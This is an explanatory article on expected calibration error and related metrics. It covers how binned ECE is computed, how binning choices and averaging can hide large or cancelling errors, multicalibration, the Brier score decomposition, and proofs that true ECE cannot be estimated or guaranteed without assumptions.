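# Expected calibration error and uniform bounds: what binned calibration metrics can and cannot certify

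## How expected calibration error is computed

Many predictive models attach a probability to each prediction, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises in one number how well these probabilities match what happens. To compute it, an analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its predictions that came true, and averages the gaps across bins. People often take a low ECE as proof that they can trust a model's probabilities.

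An average error can be small even when a few predictions are badly off. A uniform bound instead limits the error at every threshold, on every interval or in every bin at once, with a stated probability. What either one guarantees depends on exactly which quantity is averaged or bounded.

### Confidence, outcome and perfect calibration

Write f(X) for the probability that a model attaches to its prediction about an input X. This is the model's confidence, or score. The outcome Y equals 1 if the predicted event happened, or if the model's answer was right, and 0 otherwise. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among predictions with confidence p, a fraction p come true, for every p the model uses:

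E[Y | f(X) = p] = p

The left-hand side is the average outcome among all cases with confidence p. Since Y is 0 or 1, that average is the frequency of Y = 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which we expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction of 0.7 misses its outcome by 0.3 if it turns out right and by 0.7 if it turns out wrong. But if seven out of ten predictions at 0.7 come true, the predicted probability exactly matches the observed frequency, as Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Calibration also doesn't make a model useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set of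 half dogs and half cats, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish the two.

### Reliability diagrams

Forecasters were using reliability diagrams to check calibration by eye decades before machine learning researchers studied it. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its predicted probability. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence (for example, events predicted at 0.8 happen 65% of the time), and points above it indicate underconfidence.

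When a forecaster uses only round values such as 0, 10% and 20%, the diagram is easy to draw by counting how often it rained after forecasts of each value. But classifiers output probabilities on a continuous scale, so nearly every prediction has a different confidence, and the observed frequency at any exact value is 0 or 1. The usual solution is to group nearby confidences into bins and plot one point for each bin. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) call this "binning and counting" in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, and show that the diagram depends on the choice of bins. They drew it for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins and got three drastically different curves.

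Some authors place each point in the diagram at the middle of its bin, but Lane advises placing it at the mean confidence of the bin's predictions, since these may cluster near one edge. The diagram also does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal may be based on only five predictions, so careful authors print a histogram of the confidences alongside.

### From a diagram to a number

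Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, reduced the diagram to two statistics, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the maximum calibration error. They needed scores to compare recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's confidences using held-out data. They sorted the predictions, partitioned them into ten bins, and took the average gap and the largest gap. They repeated the definitions in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), the conference paper that later authors usually cite as the origin of ECE.

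Both papers concern yes-or-no events and the probability of "yes". Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that the 2015 definition is ambiguous about how to form the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues chose their own conventions, using 15 bins of equal width and only the probability of the model's top answer. They used this version to argue that modern neural networks are much more overconfident than older ones. Their paper prompted a lot of research on calibration, and their conventions spread with it.

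### True ECE and binned ECE

Two different quantities go by the name ECE, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The first, true ECE, is a property of the model and of the whole population of cases it might meet:

true ECE = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ]

The true expected calibration error (ECE) is the average, over all predictions, of the distance between a prediction's confidence and the real frequency of the event at that confidence. This definition uses no bins. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and come true 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and come true 60% of the time. The model's true ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

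Binned ECE is a number that an analyst computes from a finite set of n predictions:

binned ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here k indexes the bins, nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, accₖ is the fraction of them that came true (the bin's accuracy), and confₖ is their mean confidence. The weight nₖ/n is the bin's mass, its share of all predictions.

As the data grow without limit and the bins stay fixed, each bin's accuracy and mean confidence converge to their population values, and so does binned ECE. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes out this limit, population ECE with fixed bins, separately from the empirical quantity. The limit can still differ from true ECE because predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low cancel within a bin before the absolute value is taken. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can therefore lower the population calibration error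 or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

Guo and colleagues justify their formula by noting that, with many samples, binned ECE approaches a sum that approximates the integral defining true ECE. This is fair if the real frequency changes smoothly and only a little across each bin. Otherwise, more data alone will not close the gap. In small samples, chance differences between accuracy and confidence also push the sum up. Binned ECE can be higher or lower than true ECE.

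Papers disagree on which quantity "ECE" names and what its first E stands for. Kumar and colleagues use "ECE" for the population quantity, while Guo and colleagues use it for the binned one. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, object that binned ECE is not a proper expectation and prefer to read the E as "Estimated". The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) does the same, while *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) uses "empirical". The ECE reported for a trained model on a test set is almost always a binned ECE.

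### The computation step by step

With equal-width bins, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Take n predictions on data that played no part in training the model. Record the confidence and the outcome of each.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. By Guo and colleagues' convention each interval includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so a confidence of exactly 0.6 belongs to the bin from 0.5 to 0.6.
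3. Put every prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
4. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
5. Take the absolute difference between them, multiply it by the bin's mass, and add up the products. Empty bins contribute nothing.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and with ten equal-width bins all of them land in just four.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Mass × gap |
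|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to 0.04, which is the binned ECE. Many papers would report it as 4%. The model is overconfident in the lowest and highest of these bins and underconfident in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, but the absolute value removes the direction of each error, so a reader can't tell from 0.04 alone whether to raise or lower the model's probabilities.

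### The largest gap and the root mean square

Maximum calibration error (MCE) keeps the largest gap and ignores the masses:

MCE = maxₖ |accₖ − confₖ|

In the example it is 0.05. The root-mean-square calibration error keeps the masses but squares the gaps before averaging, then takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (accₖ − confₖ)² )

Three of the four bins have a gap of 0.05, and together they hold 80% of the predictions. The weighted sum of the squared gaps is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002, and its square root is about 0.045.

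Lane writes all of these as one formula, which raises each gap to a power r, averages the results weighted by mass, and takes the r-th root. With r = 1 this is ECE, with r = 2 it is the root-mean-square error, and as r grows without limit it approaches MCE. For the same bins and the same data, ECE is never larger than the root-mean-square error, which is never larger than MCE. In the example the three numbers are close together because the non-zero gaps are all equal. In other cases the measures can be very far apart. One of Guo and colleagues' networks, trained to read house numbers in street photographs, had an ECE of 0.44% and an MCE of 19.36%.

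For high-risk applications, where reliable confidence is "absolutely necessary", Guo and colleagues suggested minimising the worst-case deviation, which MCE estimates. But a bin with only a handful of predictions can show a huge gap by chance, and because MCE does not weight bins by how many predictions they hold, that one bin may determine the result. Below their table of MCE values, Guo and colleagues warn that the measure seems very sensitive to the binning scheme and is less suited to small test sets. The 19.36% may therefore be a real failure in a thinly populated region or mostly noise, and the two summary numbers are not enough to tell which.

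### What the analyst has to choose

None of these formulas specifies the bins. The most visible choice is how many to use, which can change the ECE substantially. With a single bin, ECE equals the absolute difference between overall accuracy and overall mean confidence. In the example these are 0.78 and 0.79, so the ECE falls from 0.04 to 0.01 as the original underconfident bin offsets the overconfident ones. Two equal-width bins would give the same result because no prediction lies below 0.5. If every prediction has its own bin, each gap is the distance between a confidence and an outcome of 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.7 would then have an expected ECE of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

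Nixon and colleagues describe choosing the number of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance. Wide bins hide calibration errors, but narrow bins hold fewer predictions, so the error in each is measured less precisely. By convention, papers often use 10 or 15 bins. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead puts about 100 predictions in each bin, so the number of bins depends on the size of the test set.

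The bin edges must also be chosen. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, whereas equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) proposed equal-mass bins because the confidences of language-processing models cluster near 0 and 1, leaving too few cases in the middle equal-width bins for a stable estimate. For image classifiers, Nixon and colleagues observe that one or two equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a more recent study of tissue images from several medical centres, uses 15 equal-mass bins to avoid empty bins at high confidence.

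Where predictions are rare, an equal-mass bin must cover a wide range of confidence to include enough of them, so it may average together cases that have little in common. The diagram also remains unstable when many predictions share exactly the same confidence at the edge of a bin. On real classifiers, these binning choices can change which recalibration method comes out best.

A classifier with many classes produces a probability for each of them, and the analyst must decide which ones to check. Top-label ECE, the usual version, checks only the highest probability. Kumar and colleagues show why that may not be enough with the example of a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be right as well. Class-wise versions compute the error separately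 for each class and then average. (Kumar and colleagues call theirs the marginal calibration error, or MCE, an abbreviation also used for the maximum calibration error, which is a different metric.) With hundreds of classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and dominate the average, so some analysts drop everything below a threshold such as 0.01.

Even with two classes, the ECE can depend on whether it is computed from the probability of one class or from the model's confidence in its top answer. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 in half the cases, where the real frequency is 0.8, and a probability of 0.1 in the other half, where "yes" never happens. The ECE is 0.1 when computed from the probability of "yes", but zero when computed from the top answer, because the model's confidence is then always 0.9 and it is right 80% of the time in one half and 100%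 in the other, or 90% overall.

The last choice is the exponent applied to the gaps. *h-calibration* (2025) reports that exponent 1 with equal-width bins is the most common setting for ECE. Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps in their experiments because squaring makes the measure more sensitive to extremely poor calibration, which tends to do more harm in applications. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated theorem proving, also uses squares. Each model states its confidence in a proof before a verifier accepts or rejects it, and the benchmark reports the root-mean-square error over 398 problems.

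Changing only the exponent applied to the gaps can reverse which of two classifiers has the lower calibration error. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports the error with both absolute and squared gaps for several recalibrated image classifiers. Each was tested on a mixture of ordinary images and images from unrelated sources, and every answer on an unrelated image counted as wrong. With absolute gaps, a classifier of house numbers had an average error of 10.9%, slightly lower than the 11.3% of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With squared gaps, the house-number classifier had the higher error, at 22.3% against 14.7%.

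## Constructed examples: how a low average hides large errors

A model can have an ECE below half a percent and still assign a badly wrong confidence to one prediction in a hundred. It can also have a binned ECE of zero while all its confidences are wrong. The examples below show how this happens. They assume unlimited data, so that each bin's accuracy equals the real frequency of the event in that bin. In practice, sampling noise adds further error.

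### Large errors in a small share of predictions

Suppose that for 9,900 out of every 10,000 predictions, a model's confidence matches the real frequency. The other 100 all have confidence 0.99, so someone relying on them would expect one to be wrong, but 40 are. If these 100 predictions are the only ones in their bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39. The bin holds 1% of all predictions, so the binned ECE is 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039, or about 0.4%.

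ECE weights each error by how common the predictions are, which may have little to do with how much the error matters. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a model of disease risk that is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, the overall calibration error barely changes, yet we would not want to use the model to make decisions about them.

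The root-mean-square error in the example is 0.039, ten times the ECE, and the maximum calibration error is 0.39. But the maximum is this large only because the bad predictions are alone in their bin. If the bin also held 900 calibrated predictions with confidence 0.95, its gap would fall to 0.039. The ECE would still be 0.0039, because the bin would have ten times as many predictions and a tenth of the gap.

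Some papers, such as *Socrates Loss* (2026), which is about training classifiers, leave out the maximum calibration error because it is sensitive to sparsely populated bins. Readers then see only the average, in which errors on rare predictions count least.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose half the predictions in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and come true 97% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and come true 73% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero, but the confidence of every prediction is off by 0.15. If the model makes no other predictions, its binned ECE is 0 and its true ECE is 0.15.

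Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen with any fixed set of bins, however narrow. Their construction requires a model whose confidence varies continuously with its input and takes each value from 0 to 1 exactly once.

1. Choose the inputs so that the confidences are spread evenly over a narrow range around 0.5, such as 0.49 to 0.51.
2. For each bin that overlaps this range, find the mean confidence p of the predictions in it.
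3. Let the event always happen for the lowest share p of the confidences in that bin, and never for the rest.

In this construction, each bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence, so the binned error is zero. But at any single confidence the event's true frequency is either 0 or 1, while the confidence is close to 0.5, so the true error is at least 0.49. For example, if one bin covers the whole range, the event always happens when the confidence is below 0.5 and never when it is above.

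The proof that binning never raises the population error is short. Write g(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p] − p for the signed error at confidence p. The gap in a bin is the absolute value of the average of g over that bin, whereas true ECE averages the absolute value of g. By Jensen's inequality, the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values:

|E[g(f(X)) | f(X) in bin k]| ≤ E[|g(f(X))| | f(X) in bin k]

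Multiplying both sides by the bin's mass and summing over the bins gives binned ECE ≤ true ECE. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, binned ECE is |½ × 0.15 − ½ × 0.15| = 0 and true ECE is 0.15.

The same argument applies when an analyst splits existing bins into smaller ones, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The population error then either stays the same or rises toward true ECE. Going from 15 equal-width bins to 30 splits each bin in two, but going from 10 to 15 removes most of the old edges, so the error may rise or fall.

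Gopalan and Hu discuss an even simpler case with two equally common kinds of input. The event never happens for the first kind and always happens for the second, and a model gives them confidences of 0.49 and 0.51. With 15 equal-width bins, both confidences fall in the middle bin, where the average confidence and the event frequency are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is zero. With 10 bins, the edge at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.49.

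It is debatable how bad such a model is. Moving both confidences by 0.01, to 0.5, would make it perfectly calibrated. Similarly, the model with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 would become perfectly calibrated if its confidence were always 0.85. But it would then give the same confidence to predictions that come true 97% of the time and predictions that come true 73% of the time, so its users would know less than they could.

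### Very small probabilities

ECE measures differences between probabilities, not ratios. Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.001 in every case for an event whose real frequency is 0.01. The model understates the risk tenfold, predicting 1,000 events in a million cases when 10,000 happen, but its ECE is only 0.009. Forecasting 0.500 for an event with a frequency of 0.509 would give the same ECE, though few people would care about that error.

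Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and fully prevents a loss of 200 units. It is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/200, or 0.005. A user who believes the forecast of 0.001 skips the precaution. Because the true probability is 0.01, that user loses 0.01 × 200 = 2 units per case on average, twice what the precaution would have cost.

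Gopalan and Hu present a theorem that limits such losses. If a decision's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, acting on a model's probabilities as if they were calibrated loses, on average, at most twice the true ECE compared with the best possible use of the same probabilities. In the example this limit is 0.018. The user's avoidable loss of 1 unit, divided by 200 to put it on the same scale, is 0.005, so the theorem holds. But in the original units the limit is 3.6, more than three times the price of the precaution. When the worst possible loss is much larger than the price of preventing it, a low ECE doesn't show that users can safely act on the forecasts.

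Top-label ECE may leave out small probabilities, as in the tumour example, and checking each class separately does not fully solve the problem. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that the top-label and class-wise errors can both be zero while the full list of class probabilities is far from the real frequencies. With ten classes, the root-mean-square distance between them can be at least 0.94.

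### Opposite errors at the same confidence

Narrower bins can separate predictions only if their confidences differ, as 0.82 and 0.88 do. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.7 to everyone in two groups of equal size. The event happens to 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Overall it happens to 70%, so even the true ECE is zero, although the model's confidence is off by 0.2 in each group.

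In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built a more realistic version with 10,000 points in three clusters. The model's confidences were right in the first cluster, but the real log-odds of the event were shifted down by 1 in the second and up by 1 in the third. Where the model's confidence is 0.5, the real probabilities are about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73. If the clusters are equally common, these average exactly 0.5, and the average at a confidence of 0.9 is about 0.88. The reliability diagram for all the data still looked close to calibrated.

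They then searched for such regions in the predictions of twelve language models on four benchmarks. Their method learns from training data which kinds of input have similar errors, then marks out regions of overconfidence and underconfidence in separate test data. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions than overall. In those 18 cases, the worse region held 41% of the test examples on average, so the hidden errors were not confined to a few unusual inputs.

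*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the part of the error that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. This loss can be large even in a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy. The paper reports it in modern image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data.

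An analyst who knows the relevant groups can check calibration separately in each. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea as a standard of fairness. Its example is a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the community, but they harm the members who are well able to repay.

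Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a specified list. The groups may overlap, and the list can include every sufficiently large group defined by a given type of simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes. They limited the list because calibration within every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

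*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a definition based on ECE:

multicalibration error = max over groups G of Σₚ |E[1{X in G} · 1{f(X) = p} · (Y − f(X))]|

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every confidence p the model uses. In the example with two groups, each group's sum is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the multicalibration error is 0.1 although the ECE is zero. This definition does not divide by the size of the group, so if a group makes up 1% of the population and the model is off by 0.39 for all its members, the group's sum is only 0.0039, as in the first example. An analyst who cares about small groups therefore has to look at the gap within each one.

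Multicalibration also requires more data. Learning a model with an ordinary calibration error of at most ε requires on the order of ε⁻² examples, because a constant forecast is enough. The paper proves that multicalibration requires on the order of ε⁻³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.01, that means roughly a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. With a short, fixed list of groups, multicalibration still requires on the order of ε⁻² examples.

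In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) compute a calibration error for each group and report the largest, after giving less weight to groups whose estimates are noisier. They found that the metric became noisy without these weights. Because of the weights, a small group needs a larger error than a big one to determine the result.

### The constant forecast and the Brier score

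The easiest way to get a true ECE of zero is to always forecast the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, like the model that outputs 0.5 for every picture of a dog or cat. A classifier can do much the same without losing accuracy. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) describe an "absurd" modification that keeps each of a model's answers but replaces its confidence with the model's overall accuracy. The ECE falls to zero, but the confidences no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that language models can come close to this unintentionally when their confidences cluster near their average accuracy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on finite samples, always forecasting the base rate can achieve a lower ECE than giving the true probability of each event,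 so a forecaster judged only on ECE can have an incentive to do it.

The Brier score removes this incentive. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = E[(f(X) − Y)²]

Suppose an event has probability q and the forecast is p. The expected squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast and the second is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. This property is called strict propriety, and ECE lacks it.

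The Brier score also splits into parts that show what the constant forecast is missing. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the derivation in two steps. The first separates the randomness that remains once we know the confidence from the squared calibration error:

Brier score = E[Var(Y | f(X))] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | f(X)])²]

The second uses the law of total variance to write the remaining randomness as Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | f(X)]). This gives:

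Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is Var(Y), the variance of the outcome, which no forecaster can change. Resolution is Var(E[Y | f(X)]), which measures how much the real frequency varies across confidence levels. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better despite its name. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score has a decomposition of this kind.

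A constant forecast has zero resolution because it never separates one case from another. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. The table compares three forecasters. The last one can tell the two kinds of day apart but is slightly overconfident.

| Forecasts | True ECE | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
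| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |

The first two forecasters have the same ECE, and the third has the worst. The third's Brier score is almost as good as the second's, and both are far better than the first's.

The Brier score needs no bins, so it also reflects errors that cancel within one. In the bin with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, the model's Brier score is 0.1356. A constant forecast of 0.85 would score better, at 0.1275, although both have a binned ECE of zero. If an analyst computes the Brier score's three components from bins, they no longer add up to the score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, gives the missing terms, the variance of the forecasts within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. In this example,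 the variance term adds 0.0009 and the covariance term adds 0.0072, because the higher confidence goes with the lower observed frequency.

But the Brier score is no better at exposing rare errors. The 100 overconfident predictions in the first example add only 0.01 × 0.39² ≈ 0.0015 to it, and forecasting 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 0.009², less than 0.0001. A high Brier score is also hard to interpret on its own, since it may reflect a poor model or an event that is hard to predict.

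### What a low binned ECE does establish

A low binned ECE still rules out some calibration errors. Let wₖ be the mass of bin k and dₖ = accₖ − confₖ its signed gap. Then binned ECE = Σₖ wₖ|dₖ|. Three inequalities follow, and they hold exactly with unlimited data.

**The overall bias is at most the ECE.** The difference between the model's overall accuracy and its mean confidence is Σₖ wₖdₖ. Its absolute value can't exceed the ECE, Σₖ wₖ|dₖ|, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the first sum but not in the second. A model with a binned ECE of 0.02 and a mean confidence of 0.80 therefore has an accuracy between 0.78 and 0.82.

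**The share of predictions in bins with a gap of at least t is at most ECE/t.** If these bins hold a share s of the predictions, they contribute at least s × t to the ECE, so s × t ≤ ECE. With an ECE of 0.02, at most 20% of predictions can be in bins with a gap of 0.1 or more, and at most 4% in bins with a gap of 0.5 or more.

**A bin with a fraction w of the predictions can have a gap |d| as large as ECE/w.** The bin contributes w|d| to the ECE, and no bin can contribute more than the whole ECE, so |d| ≤ ECE/w. The gap reaches this limit when all the error is in that bin, as in the first example, where 0.0039/0.01 = 0.39. With an ECE of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.04 in a bin with half the predictions, but it could be 0.4 in a bin with 5% of them. At that ECE, the inequality sets no useful limit for a bin with 2% or less, since no gap can be larger than 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05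 in a bin with 1% of the predictions, the ECE would have to be 0.0005 or lower.

The same inequalities hold for true ECE, with individual confidences in place of bins. Gopalan and Hu write true ECE as the largest value of E[b(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] over all functions b with values between −1 and 1. This formula extends the inequalities to any region of confidence. Setting b to 1 inside a region of mass w and 0 outside it shows that the conditional gap in that region is at most the true ECE divided by w.

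Binned ECE gives this guarantee only for regions made up of whole bins. A user who acts on predictions with confidence above 0.85 uses only part of the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. In the cancellation example, the model has a binned ECE of zero, but the predictions that user acts on have confidence 0.88 and come true 73% of the time.

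## Proofs that true ECE cannot be estimated without assumptions

A low true ECE would limit the conditional gap in every region of confidence, not only in whole bins, so users would most like to know this number. But if a model's confidences vary continuously, no method can estimate true ECE reliably for every possible population, however much data the analyst collects. Researchers avoid this problem by making assumptions about the population, changing the model, accepting a one-sided bound or measuring something else.

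### Two populations that look the same

Computing true ECE requires the real frequency of the event at each confidence. But a classifier's confidences rarely repeat, so a confidence such as 0.70312 usually comes with only one outcome. Outcomes at 0.70311 and 0.70314 help only if the real frequency is similar there, which the definition of ECE does not require.

One proof uses two populations in which a model's confidences all lie very close to 0.5 and never repeat. In the first, every outcome is a fair coin flip, so the true ECE is about 0. In the second, a fair coin flip made in advance fixes the outcome for each possible confidence. The true frequency at each confidence is therefore 0 or 1, and the true ECE is about 0.5. An analyst who sees each confidence only once can't tell the populations apart, because the outcomes in both look like fair coin flips. Any method will give the same answer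 on average in both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a general version of this result for the squared calibration error, E[(E[Y | f(X)] − f(X))²]. Suppose the model can output every value in some interval around c. Then for any estimator and any sample size, the worst-case distance between the estimator's average output and the true value is at least c(1 − c)/2. For c = 0.5 this is 0.125, half the difference between the squared calibration errors of the two populations above.

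Chatterjee and Barber also prove that for any one fixed model and population, a simple estimator approaches the true squared error as the data grow. But no sample size is large enough for every population. For any sample size, there is some population in which the real frequency changes too quickly from one confidence to the next for the sample to reveal it. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Lee and others that assuming the frequency changes continuously doesn't help. A continuous curve can still swing up and down many times between two neighbouring data points.

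### What a guarantee of low ECE requires

A developer might instead look for a training or recalibration procedure that always produces a model with a low true ECE, so that there is no need to measure it. In 2020, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that such a procedure must restrict the model's output. If its models become calibrated as the data grow, whatever the distribution, then with enough data they can output at most countably many different values. (A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, which is possible for all fractions but not for all numbers between 0 and 1.) The proof is by contradiction:

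1. Suppose the model's output is continuous, and the procedure guarantees with probability 1 − α that each confidence is within ε of the real frequency. The range from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε is then a confidence interval for that frequency, and it shrinks as calibration improves.
2. The guarantee must also hold in populations like the one with the written list, where the real frequency at each confidence equals the outcome itself. There, the interval must contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability 1 − α.
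3. The data do not reveal which kind of population they came from. The interval must therefore contain the outcome just as often when outcomes are coin flips, which is possible only if it is wide.

Gupta and colleagues show that at any sample size, the average length of the interval is at least 0.5 − α for some distribution. At 90% coverage this bound is 0.4, so more data cannot guarantee a shorter average length than that.

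Their theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove a version for a fixed number of examples n. It uses two quantities:

- The effective support size S_γ is the smallest number of distinct confidences that together account for at least a share 1 − γ of the model's predictions.
- The effective variance σ²_γ measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. It is the smallest value of E[Var(Y | X) · 1{X in A}] over all sets A of inputs with mass at least γ. If every outcome is a fair coin flip, it equals γ/4.

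Suppose a procedure trained on n examples returns a model with a true ECE of at most c with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution. Then, for every distribution,

P(S_γ ≤ n²) ≥ 1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n) / σ²_γ

where e is about 2.718. For example, take 10,000 training examples, c = δ = 0.001, γ = 0.2 and outcomes that are coin flips. The right-hand side is then about 0.77. So with a probability of at least 0.77, at least 80% of the model's predictions use no more than 100 million distinct values.

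That may sound like a generous allowance, but a model with a continuous output has an infinite effective support, so it fails the condition at any n. The proof shows why values have to repeat:

1. Draw a pool of n² examples and treat it as a population of its own. Since the guarantee covers every distribution, it covers this pool too.
2. Train the model on n random draws from the pool. More than half the time, these draws contain no repeats, and the procedure then receives the same kind of data as it would from the original population.
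3. Within the pool, a confidence that occurs only once has a real frequency of exactly 0 or 1, given by that one example's outcome. If outcomes are hard to predict, the gap there is usually large.
4. The average gap in the pool can therefore be small only if most confidences occur more than once among the n² examples. This requires the model to concentrate its predictions on a limited number of values.

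Meeting the condition does not guarantee a low ECE. Rounding every confidence to six decimals leaves about a million possible values, well under the 100 million in the example, but 10,000 examples are far too few to learn the real frequency at each value. The theorem is also weak for looser guarantees. With c = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and coin-flip outcomes again, the bound is above zero only if γ exceeds about 0.65, so it restricts only about a third of the predictions. That is still enough to rule out a procedure that always returns a model with a fully continuous output.

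The theorem also rules out a reliable test of whether a model's true ECE is below c. If such a test existed, a developer could train any model on half the data and test it on the other half. The developer would keep the model if it passed and otherwise replace it with a constant forecast of the base rate, which has a low ECE. This procedure would guarantee a low ECE for every distribution, yet it would return a continuous model whenever one passed, which contradicts the theorem.

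### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

These results apply directly to two popular recalibration methods. Platt scaling puts a model's score through a logistic curve whose slope and offset the analyst fits to held-out data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the model's confidence by a single fitted number T:

log(q / (1 − q)) = (1/T) · log(p / (1 − p))

Both methods use a continuous, strictly increasing function, so different confidences remain different after recalibration. If f(X) is the original confidence and h is the fitted function, then E[Y | h(f(X))] = E[Y | f(X)]. Recalibration therefore changes the stated probabilities but leaves the same unknown frequencies to estimate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that neither method can guarantee a low true ECE for every distribution if the original output is continuous.

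These methods can still calibrate a model well with little data if the real frequency follows a curve of the shape they fit. But the developer is then relying on that shape, and if it is wrong, more data may not help. Rossellini and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has only four confidences (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), all equally common. Each value occurs often enough that its real frequency is easy to estimate, but Platt scaling leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve passes through all four frequencies.

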